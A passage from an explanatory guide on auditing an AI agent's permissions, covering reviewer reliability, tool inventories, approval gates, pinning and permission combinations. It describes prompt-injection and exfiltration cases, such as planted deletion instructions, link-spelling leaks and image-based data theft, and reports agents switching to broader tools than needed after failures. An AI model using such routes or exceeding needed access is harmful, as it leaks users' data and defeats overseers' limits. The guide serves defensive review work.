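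In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students use STRIDE on a digital publishing system for newspapers. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. Two security experts marked their reports against the threats in the STRIDE checklists that applied to the system.

The teams found an average of 1.8 valid threats per hour of work, or 0.9 counting the time spent writing them up. On average, 19% of the threats a team reported were wrong, and the team missed 64% of the threats it could have found. In the third year, four teams analysed a larger model of the system that included login and access controls. They found 0.5 valid threats per hour, 24% of the threats they reported were wrong, and they missed 69% of the threats they could have found.

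The student teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 valid threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more. The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, so a reviewer's confidence that the list is clean may be weak evidence that it is.

These were students using a checklist so long that it overwhelmed them, and the experts counted every missed threat equally, however minor. A manifest with a dozen rows is much easier to cover. The 64% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much a permission reviewer would miss, but it is a good reason not to treat a review without findings as proof that there are no problems.

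Code reviewers also miss problems. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none of them found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so it may be reasonable to accept a few unnecessary questions from a reviewer, since the builder can usually answer them in a minute.

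A reviewer who can also run tests will probably do better than one who only reads. In a talk on web security, Finifter reported that reading code by hand found more problems than testing an application from outside, but that the two methods complemented each other.

### What to put in the brief

Simply telling reviewers to look for security problems can make a large difference. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a code change online. It contained two planted flaws. One put sensitive information into an error message, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

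Some participants received no special instructions. The others were told to look for security problems, and some of them also had a general security checklist or a short one tailored to the code.

| Instructions | Found the error-message flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
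| The same, with a tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The instruction roughly tripled the share of people who found the MD5 flaw and raised the share who found the other flaw from almost zero to nearly half. The eightfold increase that Braz and colleagues report is in the odds of finding a flaw, which is easy to misread as an increase in the share of people who found one.

One participant who was not given the instruction and missed the MD5 flaw had assumed there would be a separate security assessment. A colleague asked to "take a look" at an agent's setup before launch could easily make the same assumption.

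The checklists made no statistically significant difference, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. Some participants said they went back to code they had skimmed because of a checklist item. A short checklist still seems worthwhile for a permission review, mainly to make sure the reviewer has looked at every row, but it won't replace the reviewer's own knowledge. Several people with a checklist missed the MD5 flaw because they didn't know MD5 was weak, and a reviewer who doesn't know what a database role includes will have the same trouble.

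Structured questions may help people notice what they would otherwise miss. The third-year students in the STRIDE study wrote access rules for the publishing system before they used the method. None of the four teams' rules covered deleting information, although deletion was a real concern. The students also assumed that the system's features would work as designed. After using STRIDE, they wrote more thorough rules and added second layers of protection in case the first failed. The study had four teams and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer on the problem.

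The brief should probably also tell the reviewer where to start. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two threat-analysis techniques in industry. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats as those who considered it last, but fewer medium and low-priority ones. A reviewer who starts with the working folder could run out of time before reaching the riskier database login.

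In another code-review experiment, with 146 participants, developers were much better at finding a missing check on users' input when they could see how an attacker might exploit it. Many of the others missed the flaw even after a prompt.

A brief for the support-desk agent might therefore say:

> Assume that a stranger can write text that this agent will read. Work out what the stranger could make the agent disclose, change or send. Start with the permissions that could do the most harm. For each one, ask the builders which step of the task needs it.

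### Whether a second reviewer helps

If one reviewer misses a lot, an obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose each reviewer finds a share *r* of the problems, and what one misses has nothing to do with what the others miss. Together, *n* reviewers should then find:

share found = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If each reviewer finds 36% of the problems, the average for the STRIDE teams, two reviewers would find 59% and three would find 74%. The formula assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated. That assumption has some support, because Scandariato and colleagues looked closely at two kinds of threat and saw none that the teams regularly forgot. But people who work separately can still make the same mistakes.

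Software engineers once had similar hopes for programs. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the program with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

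Every program succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs, but their failures clustered. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 inputs if the failures were independent. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one student checked for only one of the two possible angles, 0 degrees and 180 degrees. An early analysis found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so common teaching wasn't the cause. The student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as others.

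Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. Permission lists have hard parts too. For example, a role called "Reader" may allow exports, and two reviewers who don't know this will probably both approve it. Writing programs is a different task from reviewing permissions, so the tenfold figure doesn't carry over, but it still suggests that a second reviewer will add less than the formula predicts.

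Hardware designers look for ways in which several components could fail together, then change the design. An organisation can similarly give its reviewers different starting points. One could work from the manifest, and the other could log in with a test credential and see what it allows. If both start with the builders' description of the agent, they may both repeat its mistakes. If there is time for only one reviewer, logging in with the test credential is probably more useful than giving a second opinion on the builders' description.

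### An AI model as reviewer

AI models have made it easy to get many opinions. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people returning to N-version programming now that a model can easily write many versions of a program. A team could likewise have a model review a manifest twenty times, but those reviews would not be independent. Repeating the review will catch some careless misses, but it won't help much with a mistake that the model makes every time.

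The problem is worse if the same model drafted the manifest. Suppose it read a tool's description, which mentions only looking up orders, and wrote "reads orders" beside the login. A fresh copy of the model reviewing the manifest would read the same description with the same habits from training, so it would probably accept the entry. It may also be more lenient toward its own work, but it could miss the error even if it isn't.

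Using a model from a different company should help somewhat, but it is unclear how much. Companies train their models on a lot of the same text, and using two universities did not prevent shared faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Giving the reviewing model different evidence seems more promising. It can work from the credential's actual scopes and the live settings, and see the draft only after it has made its own list.

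A model reviewer is also vulnerable to prompt injection. For instance, a tool's description could include an instruction for any reviewer to mark the tool as safe. The reviewing model should therefore have few permissions and no power to approve a launch. The deploying team shouldn't write the reviewer's instructions, because a prompt such as "confirm that these permissions are appropriate" encourages the model to agree.

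A model is easier to test than a human reviewer, because few people would agree to review fifty test manifests. The security team can add surplus permissions to old manifests, run the model on them, and count how many it finds and how many false alarms it raises. It can also compare the results for manifests that the model drafted with those for manifests that people wrote, which would show whether self-review is a problem. Until an organisation has results like these, it should treat the model's findings as questions for a human reviewer and give little weight to a lack of findings.

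### Who chooses and pays

A reviewer from outside the organisation may still not be independent. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for inaccurate reports, and they could serve the same plant for only three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have.

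Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- A technical agency repeated some measurements without warning. Auditors knew that there was a 20% chance of this.
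- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Among the other plants, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. The gap between reported and actual violations was especially wide for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% did.

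The changes cut false reports of compliance by 80%, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests the arrangement mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors. The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because each plant got all of them or none.

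For an agent, the equivalent would be for the security team to choose the reviewer and pay them from its own budget or a central one, and for a second person to repeat perhaps one review in five. The second reviewer can check objectively whether the first recorded a login's scopes correctly. Whether the agent needs those scopes is more a matter of judgement, and an honest reviewer could disagree with the repeat check, so tying pay to agreement would be a bad idea.

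Software teams also have less reason to hide problems than plants that faced fines or closure, so the effect on permission reviews would probably be smaller. Still, the Gujarat auditors were all third parties, and that alone did not make them truthful. An outside firm that the product manager picks and pays may well be less independent than an in-house security engineer.

### What the reviewer is allowed to see

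Even a well-chosen reviewer may reach the wrong conclusion if the organisation withholds information. The organisation may have good reason to do so, since a manifest with full details of its weak points would help an attacker.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed some of the risk reports that the AI company Anthropic writes about its own models. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also used an unredacted version to review the report on Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer with only the redacted version could underestimate the risk if a redacted passage described a weak safeguard.

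These reviews covered a company's claims about risk rather than one agent's permissions, but a manifest can have gaps too. A team might remove a note about an earlier incident because it is embarrassing, or leave out an internal system because its name is confidential. If an outside firm can't receive such details, an internal reviewer with access to them may be the better choice.

When information has to be redacted from a report, the reviewer should state whether it was important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states near the top that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A permission reviewer can include a similar statement and also list whatever the organisation refused to show. For the support-desk agent, the reviewing firm might write that it saw the database login's scopes but not the case system's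 settings, so it can't confirm which customers' cases the agent can read.

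## Listing what the agent can reach and checking each entry

The reviewer should first list everything the agent can do. The builders usually have a list already, but the reviewer should make a separate one from the running system and then compare the two.

It helps to keep three sets of permissions apart. Call the declared permissions *D*, the effective permissions *E* and the permissions the task needs *N*. Then:

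- surplus = *E* ∖ *N*, what the agent can do but doesn't need to do
- understatement = *E* ∖ *D*, what the agent can do but nobody declared
- overstatement = *D* ∖ *E*, what somebody declared but the agent can't do

The builders of a support-desk agent might describe its database login as "looks up orders" when the login also lets the agent change orders, which it doesn't need to do. That permission is both surplus and undeclared. Correcting the description would declare the permission but not remove it, so an accurate manifest can still describe an agent with far too much access.

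### Ask the running system for its tools

The reviewer connects to each tool server with a test credential that has the same scopes as the agent's, requests the list of tools and saves the whole reply, including each tool's description and inputs. Requesting the list doesn't run any of the tools. The reviewer can make the request with the MCP Inspector, a testing program from Model Context Protocol, or with Agent Audit, an open-source scanner that Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) describe in *AGENT AUDIT*.

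A July 2026 revision of the protocol made this step more reliable. According to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server's tool list no longer varies between connections. The list may still vary on servers that follow an older revision, and it may still differ between credentials.

The live list leaves out any tools that the agent's developers wrote directly into its code and any that come with the harness, such as a command line. The reviewer has to find these in the code and settings. A server's code may also contain tools that are missing from its list. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, a 2026 taxonomy, includes 16 registration faults, in which a server didn't expose a tool in a valid or usable form. A routine bug fix could make such a tool available to the agent after the review.

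A tool often does several things, so the table should have one row per action, not per tool. The tool's description may omit some of these actions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises developers to disclose extra functions, data that a tool sends elsewhere and anything it changes. These are worth looking for when reviewing the code.

### Work out what each credential allows

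Credentials may be in configuration files, environment variables or a secrets store, and some tool servers store their own credentials. For each credential, the reviewer identifies the account it belongs to and that account's roles and groups. The reviewer then lists each role's individual permissions, including any inherited from other roles, and the resources they cover.

A role's name does not show everything the role can do. A database role called "support" might include another role created for refunds, which could be why the order login can change orders. The reviewer can check what the settings suggest by using the test credential on a copy of the database, for example by trying to read, change and delete an order and to open a table unrelated to orders.

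A tool server that runs on a person's own computer may not need a separate credential, because it can use that person's account. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the code of 2,562 MCP servers and found that 1,438 used network functions, 1,237 used system functions such as starting other programs, and 613 used file functions. Many servers need these functions, so the counts don't show how many have more access than they need. But Li and colleagues point out that such servers usually run with few barriers between them and the rest of the machine. A tool described as searching local documents could also copy the keys its user needs to log in to other machines. Unless a container or similar control restricts the server, the reviewer should list everything that the user's account can reach.

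### Record limits, other agents, memory and approval gates

For each limit on files or network addresses, the reviewer finds the setting that enforces it and tries to get past the limit. If the support-desk agent may use only one working folder, the reviewer asks its file tool for something outside that folder.

If the agent can pass work to another agent, the reviewer has to list the other agent's tools too. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent whose only tool is web search. It can hand a task to an operations agent, which can send email, and the two share a memory. The research agent's tool list doesn't include email, but text it finds on the web could influence a message. In the example, a person must approve each email. Without that approval step, a review of the research agent alone would miss a serious risk.

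The reviewer records who can write to memory, which agents read it and when it expires. If the agent saves a stranger's instruction today, that instruction might affect a different customer's case next week.

Approval gates need testing because it is unclear which component is responsible for them. A tool server can prompt the user to confirm an action, or the harness can do so before it passes on the call. Model Context Protocol (2025) requires the harness to get the user's explicit consent before it calls any tool, but many harnesses don't do this by default.

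In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for confirmation steps in both MCP servers and the programs that run agents. From a sample of 1,000 code repositories in the official MCP registry, they estimated that 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step in the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They also examined 41 of these programs, all open-source (25 applications and 16 developer toolkits), and found that 32 had no approval step by default for an ordinary tool call. When they paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval.

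These are default settings, and a careful team may have turned approval on. The reviewer needs to check the particular combination of server and harness, since an approval step that works in one harness may do nothing in another. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that by default prompt the user before a destructive action. Of these, 130 can still run if the harness can't relay the prompt.

Some servers instead require the model to include a value such as "confirm=true" with its request. The model can supply this value itself, so the requirement isn't an approval gate. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues asked agents to delete one note and planted an instruction to delete another. When the planted text didn't mention the confirmation value, the models still supplied it and deleted the second note in 127 of 169 attempts. The experiment used five low-cost models, one of which never tried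 to delete the second note.

The best way to test an approval gate is to trigger it, deny the request and check that the action did not happen. The gate should also block the action when nobody responds.

### Pin what was reviewed

A tool server can change after the review. Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run commands on a computer, had a tool that accepted a command and a time limit. In the next version, the tool also accepted the name of any command interpreter. Old calls still worked, so nobody would have seen an error. But different interpreters can process the same text differently, so a rule that blocked dangerous commands in one interpreter might not block them in another.

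In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) studied 604 releases of 39 MCP servers. They found 580 changes to tools' inputs that kept all the old calls valid, and 412 of these also allowed something new. Most of the additions may have been harmless, but at least 76 changes added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. A few servers accounted for most of these 76, so the study doesn't show how common such changes are in general. They also surveyed eight MCP clients and scanners. They could determine how six handled a tool whose inputs had widened, and none of the six asked for approval again.

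*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that the registry keeps no record of tool definitions, so nobody can use it to see how a server's tools have changed. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed something else, such as their description or web address, while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes may just be better wording. More worryingly, 4.2% had moved their web address to a different host under the same registry name.

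The team should therefore pin each tool. It records the server's version and address along with a digital fingerprint of the tool's definition, and the harness refuses anything that doesn't match until somebody has checked it. The cost is the number of times that a person has to approve a change. Ameur and colleagues compared four rules on the same releases:

| When the harness asks again | Approvals needed for existing tools |
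|---|---|
| The tool's definition changes at all | 2,004 |
| Its inputs change | 1,197 |
| Its inputs may allow something new, or the software can't tell | 645 |
| Some old calls would stop working | 617 |

The last rule is a poor choice because it silently accepts all 412 changes that allowed something new. The third rule stops them and needs only 28 more approvals. But it ignores changes to a tool's description, which the model reads and an attacker could use for prompt injection. For an agent with only a few tools, checking every change is probably worthwhile.

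A pinned version can also preserve a bad default. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), version 1.3 of GitHub's MCP server created a public repository if the agent didn't specify its visibility, while version 1.4 created a private one. A team that had pinned 1.3 would have kept the riskier default, so someone still has to review new versions and decide whether to adopt them.

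Pinning also can't stop a remote service from changing. *ProbeID* (2026) describes sending the same test calls repeatedly to tools on 16 servers. Seven tools began to respond differently, although every server still reported the same version. The service may just have new data, so a different response isn't necessarily a security problem. Repeating a few harmless test calls on a schedule would at least help the team notice changes to investigate.

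### The finished table

The table needs eight columns. Here is part of it for the support-desk agent:

| Tool | Action | Resource | Reversible? | Purpose | Owner | Expiry | Enforcing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a case | Read | Every customer's cases | A leak is permanent | Gather facts for the summary | Head of support | None | None |
| Look up an order | Read | All orders | A leak is permanent | Check dates and amounts | Head of support | None | None |
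| Look up an order | Change | All orders | Only from a backup | None given | Unknown | None | None |
| Save a draft | Write | Open cases | Yes, staff can delete it | Leave a reply for staff | Head of support | None | The case system accepts only drafts from this account |
| Send an email | Send | Any address | No | Answer the customer | Head of support | None | A person approves each message |
| Open a web page | Fetch | Any address | A leak is permanent | Consult the help centre | Unknown | No credential | None |

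The order tool now has two rows, one for looking up orders and one for changing them, and the second has no stated purpose. The builders may be able to give one, but they will have to think about changing orders separately from looking them up.

The owner is the person who is responsible for the access and can agree to remove it. The last column lists what would stop the agent from exceeding its limit. An instruction in the prompt doesn't count, so the reviewer writes "none" if there is nothing else.

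The reviewer can't rely on the labels that come with tools to fill in the "Reversible?" column. MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but many servers don't use these labels well. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports that, of 98,291 tools from servers in the official registry, 65.8% had the destructive label set to true or false. But the label has no meaning for a tool also marked read-only, and only 12.9% of the tools had a value that applied. A large share of the tools came from one publisher, so the percentages may not describe a typical server.

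Even a correct label wouldn't settle whether an action can be undone. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a recent backup and somebody notices in time. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, note five separate proposals for further labels, but a reviewer couldn't learn from any of them whether a particular company's backups work. The reviewer should ask the owner how they would undo the action and how long it would take.

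### Why declarations can't be the source

The table can't be copied from what each tool's author declares, even though that would be much quicker, because authors often declare nothing. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skill listings from two marketplaces. A skill can begin with a short block of settings, in which its author can list the tools it uses. This block was readable in 6,061 listings, and only 770 of them (12.7%) declared any tools.

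They then compared the declarations with what each skill's instructions and scripts could do. A language model read all the files and identified capabilities such as running commands or using the network. These were the results for the 770 listings:

| Declaration | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the skill could do | 457 | 59% |
| Included something the skill didn't appear to use | 304 | 39% |
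| Matched | 166 | 22% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 157 listings made both kinds of error. Authors tended to leave out command execution and network access, and to list file reading unnecessarily. The comparison didn't cover passwords and other credentials, because the format has no way to declare access to them. Pandey and colleagues found evidence of credential access in 13% of all the listings.

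The "allowed-tools" field lists the tools an agent may use without asking the user first. Despite its name, it doesn't necessarily restrict the skill to those tools. In at least one major agent, the skill can still call every other tool. If a skill's author leaves the command line off the list, the entry misleads the reviewer about what the skill can reach, though the user may still get a prompt before the skill runs a command. If the author lists the command line unnecessarily, that prompt disappears, which can remove a safeguard.

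These figures come from a scanner built by Metano Labs, where some of the authors work. No outside group checked the scanner's labels. The sample also left out the most popular skills and the ones that nobody used. The 59% could be wrong by a fair amount if the model often reported capabilities that weren't there. The 12.7% is more reliable because it only requires checking whether the field is empty. It is enough to show that a reviewer who relied on declarations would usually have nothing to read.

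Mobile apps had the opposite problem. In the 2011 Android study, about a third of apps requested permissions they didn't need, and later studies of browser extensions and voice assistants also found that asking for too much was the usual error. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app couldn't use a permission it hadn't requested, so testing exposed missing permissions but not extra ones. A skill works whether or not its author declares everything, so nothing prompts the author to fix an omission.

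On Android, the declaration largely determined what the app could do, so the sets *D* and *E* from the start of this section were nearly the same. A working app had to have everything in *N*, so the remaining error was surplus. A skill's declaration doesn't limit *E*, so the skill can have too much access even when its declaration is too short. The Android study measured surplus, while Pandey and colleagues measured how well declarations matched what a skill could do, so their 59% is not an estimate of how many skills have surplus permissions.

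Enforcing the declaration would probably make authors list permissions more completely. But they might also declare every permission to avoid errors, as happened on Android, so a reviewer would still have to ask what each one is for.

### Questions for each entry

The reviewer asks five questions about each row:

- Which step of the task needs this action?
- Could a narrower scope do the same job?
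- Does anyone or anything else use this credential?
- How would somebody undo the action?
- Which control enforces each limit that the builders mention?

The most direct way to test whether an agent needs a permission is to remove it and see whether the task still works. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates a version of this test for skills. The software maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts, then picks out those that don't seem to fit the skill's stated purpose. It writes requests that a user might make and runs each one with and without the suspicious action. It confirms that the action is surplus if a language model judges that the request didn't authorise it or that the task still succeeds without it.

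SkillScope flagged 8,328 of 68,312 skills for surplus access and confirmed it in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. Wu and colleagues checked 300 of the confirmed skills by hand and estimated that about 94% of such findings were correct. One skill, meant to record and chart periods of focused work, also told the agent to collect the user's command history and network settings and send them to an outside account. The true share of skills with surplus access could be higher than 9.6%, because the method counts only actions it triggered.

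Most of the confirmed skills, 5,541 of them, had the problem at least partly in their written instructions. In 1,498 it was at least partly in the scripts, and some skills had it in both. A reviewer who reads only the scripts would miss most of these cases.

Removing actions too quickly can break legitimate tasks. In the same study, Wu and colleagues deleted every confirmed action and then tried 249 legitimate tasks. Only 144 still worked, because an action that is unnecessary for one request may be essential for another. When they instead allowed each action only for requests that needed it, all 249 worked. For the support-desk agent, the reviewer should therefore ask about monthly and yearly jobs as well as daily ones. An agent with one narrow job is easier to review than one that does many things, because fewer requests can justify a broad permission.

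A permission may be necessary but too broad. The support-desk agent needs to read cases, but probably only the one a staff member has opened. The reviewer can ask separately which actions the agent needs, on which resources, and for how long. For example, the login might need only read access to two columns of the orders table, for an hour after each request. If the system doesn't offer a narrower scope, the team may be able to route the agent's requests through a small program that accepts only a case number and returns only that case.

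If the agent shares a login with a nightly report, the login's permissions have to cover both jobs. The logs may not show which of them changed an order, and revoking the login in an emergency would stop the report too. Giving the agent a separate credential fixes these problems and is usually easy. The reviewer should search for other uses of the agent's credential as well as asking the builders, who may not know that another team copied it.

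An action that nobody can undo needs a stronger reason and a tighter limit. The reviewer should also consider how many times the agent could repeat an action, because one wrong draft is easy to delete, but deleting ten thousand could take the support team a day.

**Enforcement.** The reviewer underlines every limit that the builders mention, such as "only reads", "only our customers" or "never without approval", and asks what enforces it. Often nothing will, since Yan found exact built-in controls for only about 4% of the security rules in CLAUDE.md files. The builders can then add a control, or the reviewer can treat the permission as unlimited.

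### Agents use surplus permissions without an attacker

The June 2026 study *When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested whether agents leave surplus permissions alone. This matters because a team might accept such a permission on the grounds that the agent has no reason to use it. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broader ones. Any of the six could complete the task. An agent that needs to check a calendar might have one tool that reads the calendar and another that opens the whole workspace, including email. The scenarios contained no attacker and no hidden instructions.

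The researchers also made the narrow tools fail temporarily for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. The agent had up to five turns and could try again, switch to another narrow tool or use a broader one. They counted a violation if the agent used a broader tool before it had tried every narrow one.

Two small open models did worst, with Qwen3-8B violating least privilege in 64.9% of scenarios and LLaMA-3.1-8B in 55.9%. GPT-5.2 did much better, but it chose broader tools more often after narrow ones failed. It chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A reasonable employee might also try an alternative when a system keeps failing, but would be more likely to notice that the alternative gives access to everyone's email.

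Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably stop it from using broader tools than it needed. One such method cut a Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the share of scenarios in which it used broader tools unnecessarily rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. An instruction to prefer narrow tools helped, though less after failures. Training aimed at this problem worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use to 27.0%.

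These results come from a simulation with invented tools, and the models are now several releases old, so the percentages probably don't describe today's best agents. Real narrow tools also fail less often than these did. But every system has outages eventually, and an agent that runs thousands of times will encounter some. A test run while everything works may never show the agent using its broader tools. The reviewer can reproduce the problem by switching off a narrow tool in a copy of the system and watching what the agent does. If it turns to a broader tool that the task doesn't need, the simplest fix is to remove that tool.

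### What automated tools can extract

Software can fill in much of the table and find things that a person would overlook. Three recent programs show what is possible.

Agent Audit reads Python code and configuration files before deployment. It finds functions that the agent can call as tools, passwords and keys that developers left in files, and MCP settings that give access to too much of the file system. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 of them and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, found 10 and raised none. Zhang and colleagues built the test set themselves, so the program may do less well on unfamiliar code. Many of the vulnerabilities were ordinary coding mistakes rather than surplus permissions. A scan takes about a second, so developers can run one every time the code changes.

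AgentFlow reads Python programs that use any of five common agent frameworks and lists their agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules. It also records the links between them, such as which agent can call which tool or hand work to which other agent. A plain inventory might show that a program contains an email tool without showing which agents can use it.

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 programs to find places where text in a prompt could influence a sensitive action. They checked 100 of its warnings by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the text could reach the tool, but the tool did something less dangerous than AgentFlow had assumed, such as reading a file instead of deleting it. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no warning, and nine of them had risks that AgentFlow had missed. These figures measure its warnings,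 not whether its inventory is complete. AgentFlow missed some risks because the program attached its tools while running or through custom code, which would also leave gaps in an inventory.

The third program, mcp-sec-audit, looks for powerful capabilities in MCP servers. It can search a server's code and descriptions for suspicious patterns, or run the server in a sandbox and record which files, programs and network connections it uses. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) reports tests of both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The search flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it doesn't yet support JavaScript. The sandbox runs flagged all nine. In a separate test, the program detected 367 of 491 malicious tool descriptions (74.7%).

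The sandbox's perfect score doesn't show whether it raises false alarms, because all nine servers in the test were vulnerable. A fair test would include some safe servers. Five of the JavaScript servers also received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although they had different problems. One had outdated packages, and another imitated the name of a trusted server. The program may have been reacting to something that many JavaScript servers do when they start.

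As the JavaScript result shows, a scanner can give a server a risk score of zero because it couldn't analyze the code, and a reviewer could easily conclude that the server was safe. Before relying on any of these programs, the reviewer should check that it supports the agent's language and framework, then add a tool with a permission it obviously doesn't need and see whether the program flags that permission.

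None of the three uses the agent's credentials to log in and check what they allow. The three might find the support-desk agent's database login and the tool that uses it, but not the role that allows the login to change orders. The reviewer still has to look up that role in the database.

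## Checking combinations of permissions

The questions so far cover permissions one at a time, but some kinds of harm require two or three together. A reviewer can therefore find a good reason for every entry in the table and still approve a dangerous agent.

### Separation of duties

Finance departments have long had this problem with people. Adding suppliers to the payment system and approving payments are both normal jobs, but an employee who can do both can invent a supplier and pay it. The usual remedy is separation of duties, which means nobody has enough access to complete a sensitive process alone. *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (Groll, 2025) gives a similar example from purchasing, in which one person orders goods, falsely records that they arrived and pays for them.

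An organisation can check for these conflicts with a conflict matrix. It lists the same permissions along both sides and marks each pair that one person must not hold. A small one might look like this:

| | Create a supplier | Enter an invoice | Approve a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Create a supplier** | | Allowed | Conflict |
| **Enter an invoice** | Allowed | | Conflict |
| **Approve a payment** | Conflict | Conflict | |

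Software can compare every employee's permissions with the matrix in seconds. Writing the matrix takes much longer, because it requires understanding both the regulations and the permissions, and Groll notes that this knowledge is spread across the company. The matrix also grows quickly, since 200 permissions make 19,900 pairs.

A matrix can't represent a conflict among three permissions when every pair is acceptable. A more general rule lists *m* roles or permissions and prohibits anyone from holding *t* or more of them. For the supplier fraud, *m* and *t* are both 2.

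According to research that Groll reviews, rules about whole roles can be too strict, because they also block the harmless permissions in a role, or too loose, because someone may get the conflicting permission through a different role. For an agent, rules about actions, such as "change an order", are therefore better than rules about named tools.

Separation of duties can be static or dynamic. Under a static rule, nobody may hold two conflicting permissions. Under one kind of dynamic rule, an employee may submit and approve loan applications, but may not approve one that they submitted. A reviewer can check a static rule from the permission table before launch. Software enforces a dynamic rule while the agent runs, so the reviewer has to test that software.

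### The lethal trifecta

The best-known forbidden combination for agents comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

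An attacker can use prompt injection to steal private data from an agent that has access to the data, reads untrusted content and can send information outside the system. The attack fails if any of these three capabilities is missing. Willison argues that models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read, so the safe course is to avoid the combination.

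Companies have usually fixed such holes in their own products quickly, often by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do this when a customer combines tools from several companies, which MCP makes easy. A single tool server can also provide access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, as GitHub's did in a 2025 demonstration.

The way out is the easiest of the three to overlook. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of his notes, describes several that the builders had tried to close:

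- Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following links. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.
- Another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork, could reach only approved addresses, but these included Anthropic's own file-upload service. An attacker could supply a key to their own account and have the agent upload the user's files there.
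- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. The messages could include images from outside websites, and loading an image could send data to the site's owner.

The support-desk agent saves drafts for staff to edit. If the case system loads images when someone opens a draft, the draft can leak a customer's details before anyone has read it. Showing drafts as plain text would prevent this.

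### The Agents Rule of Two

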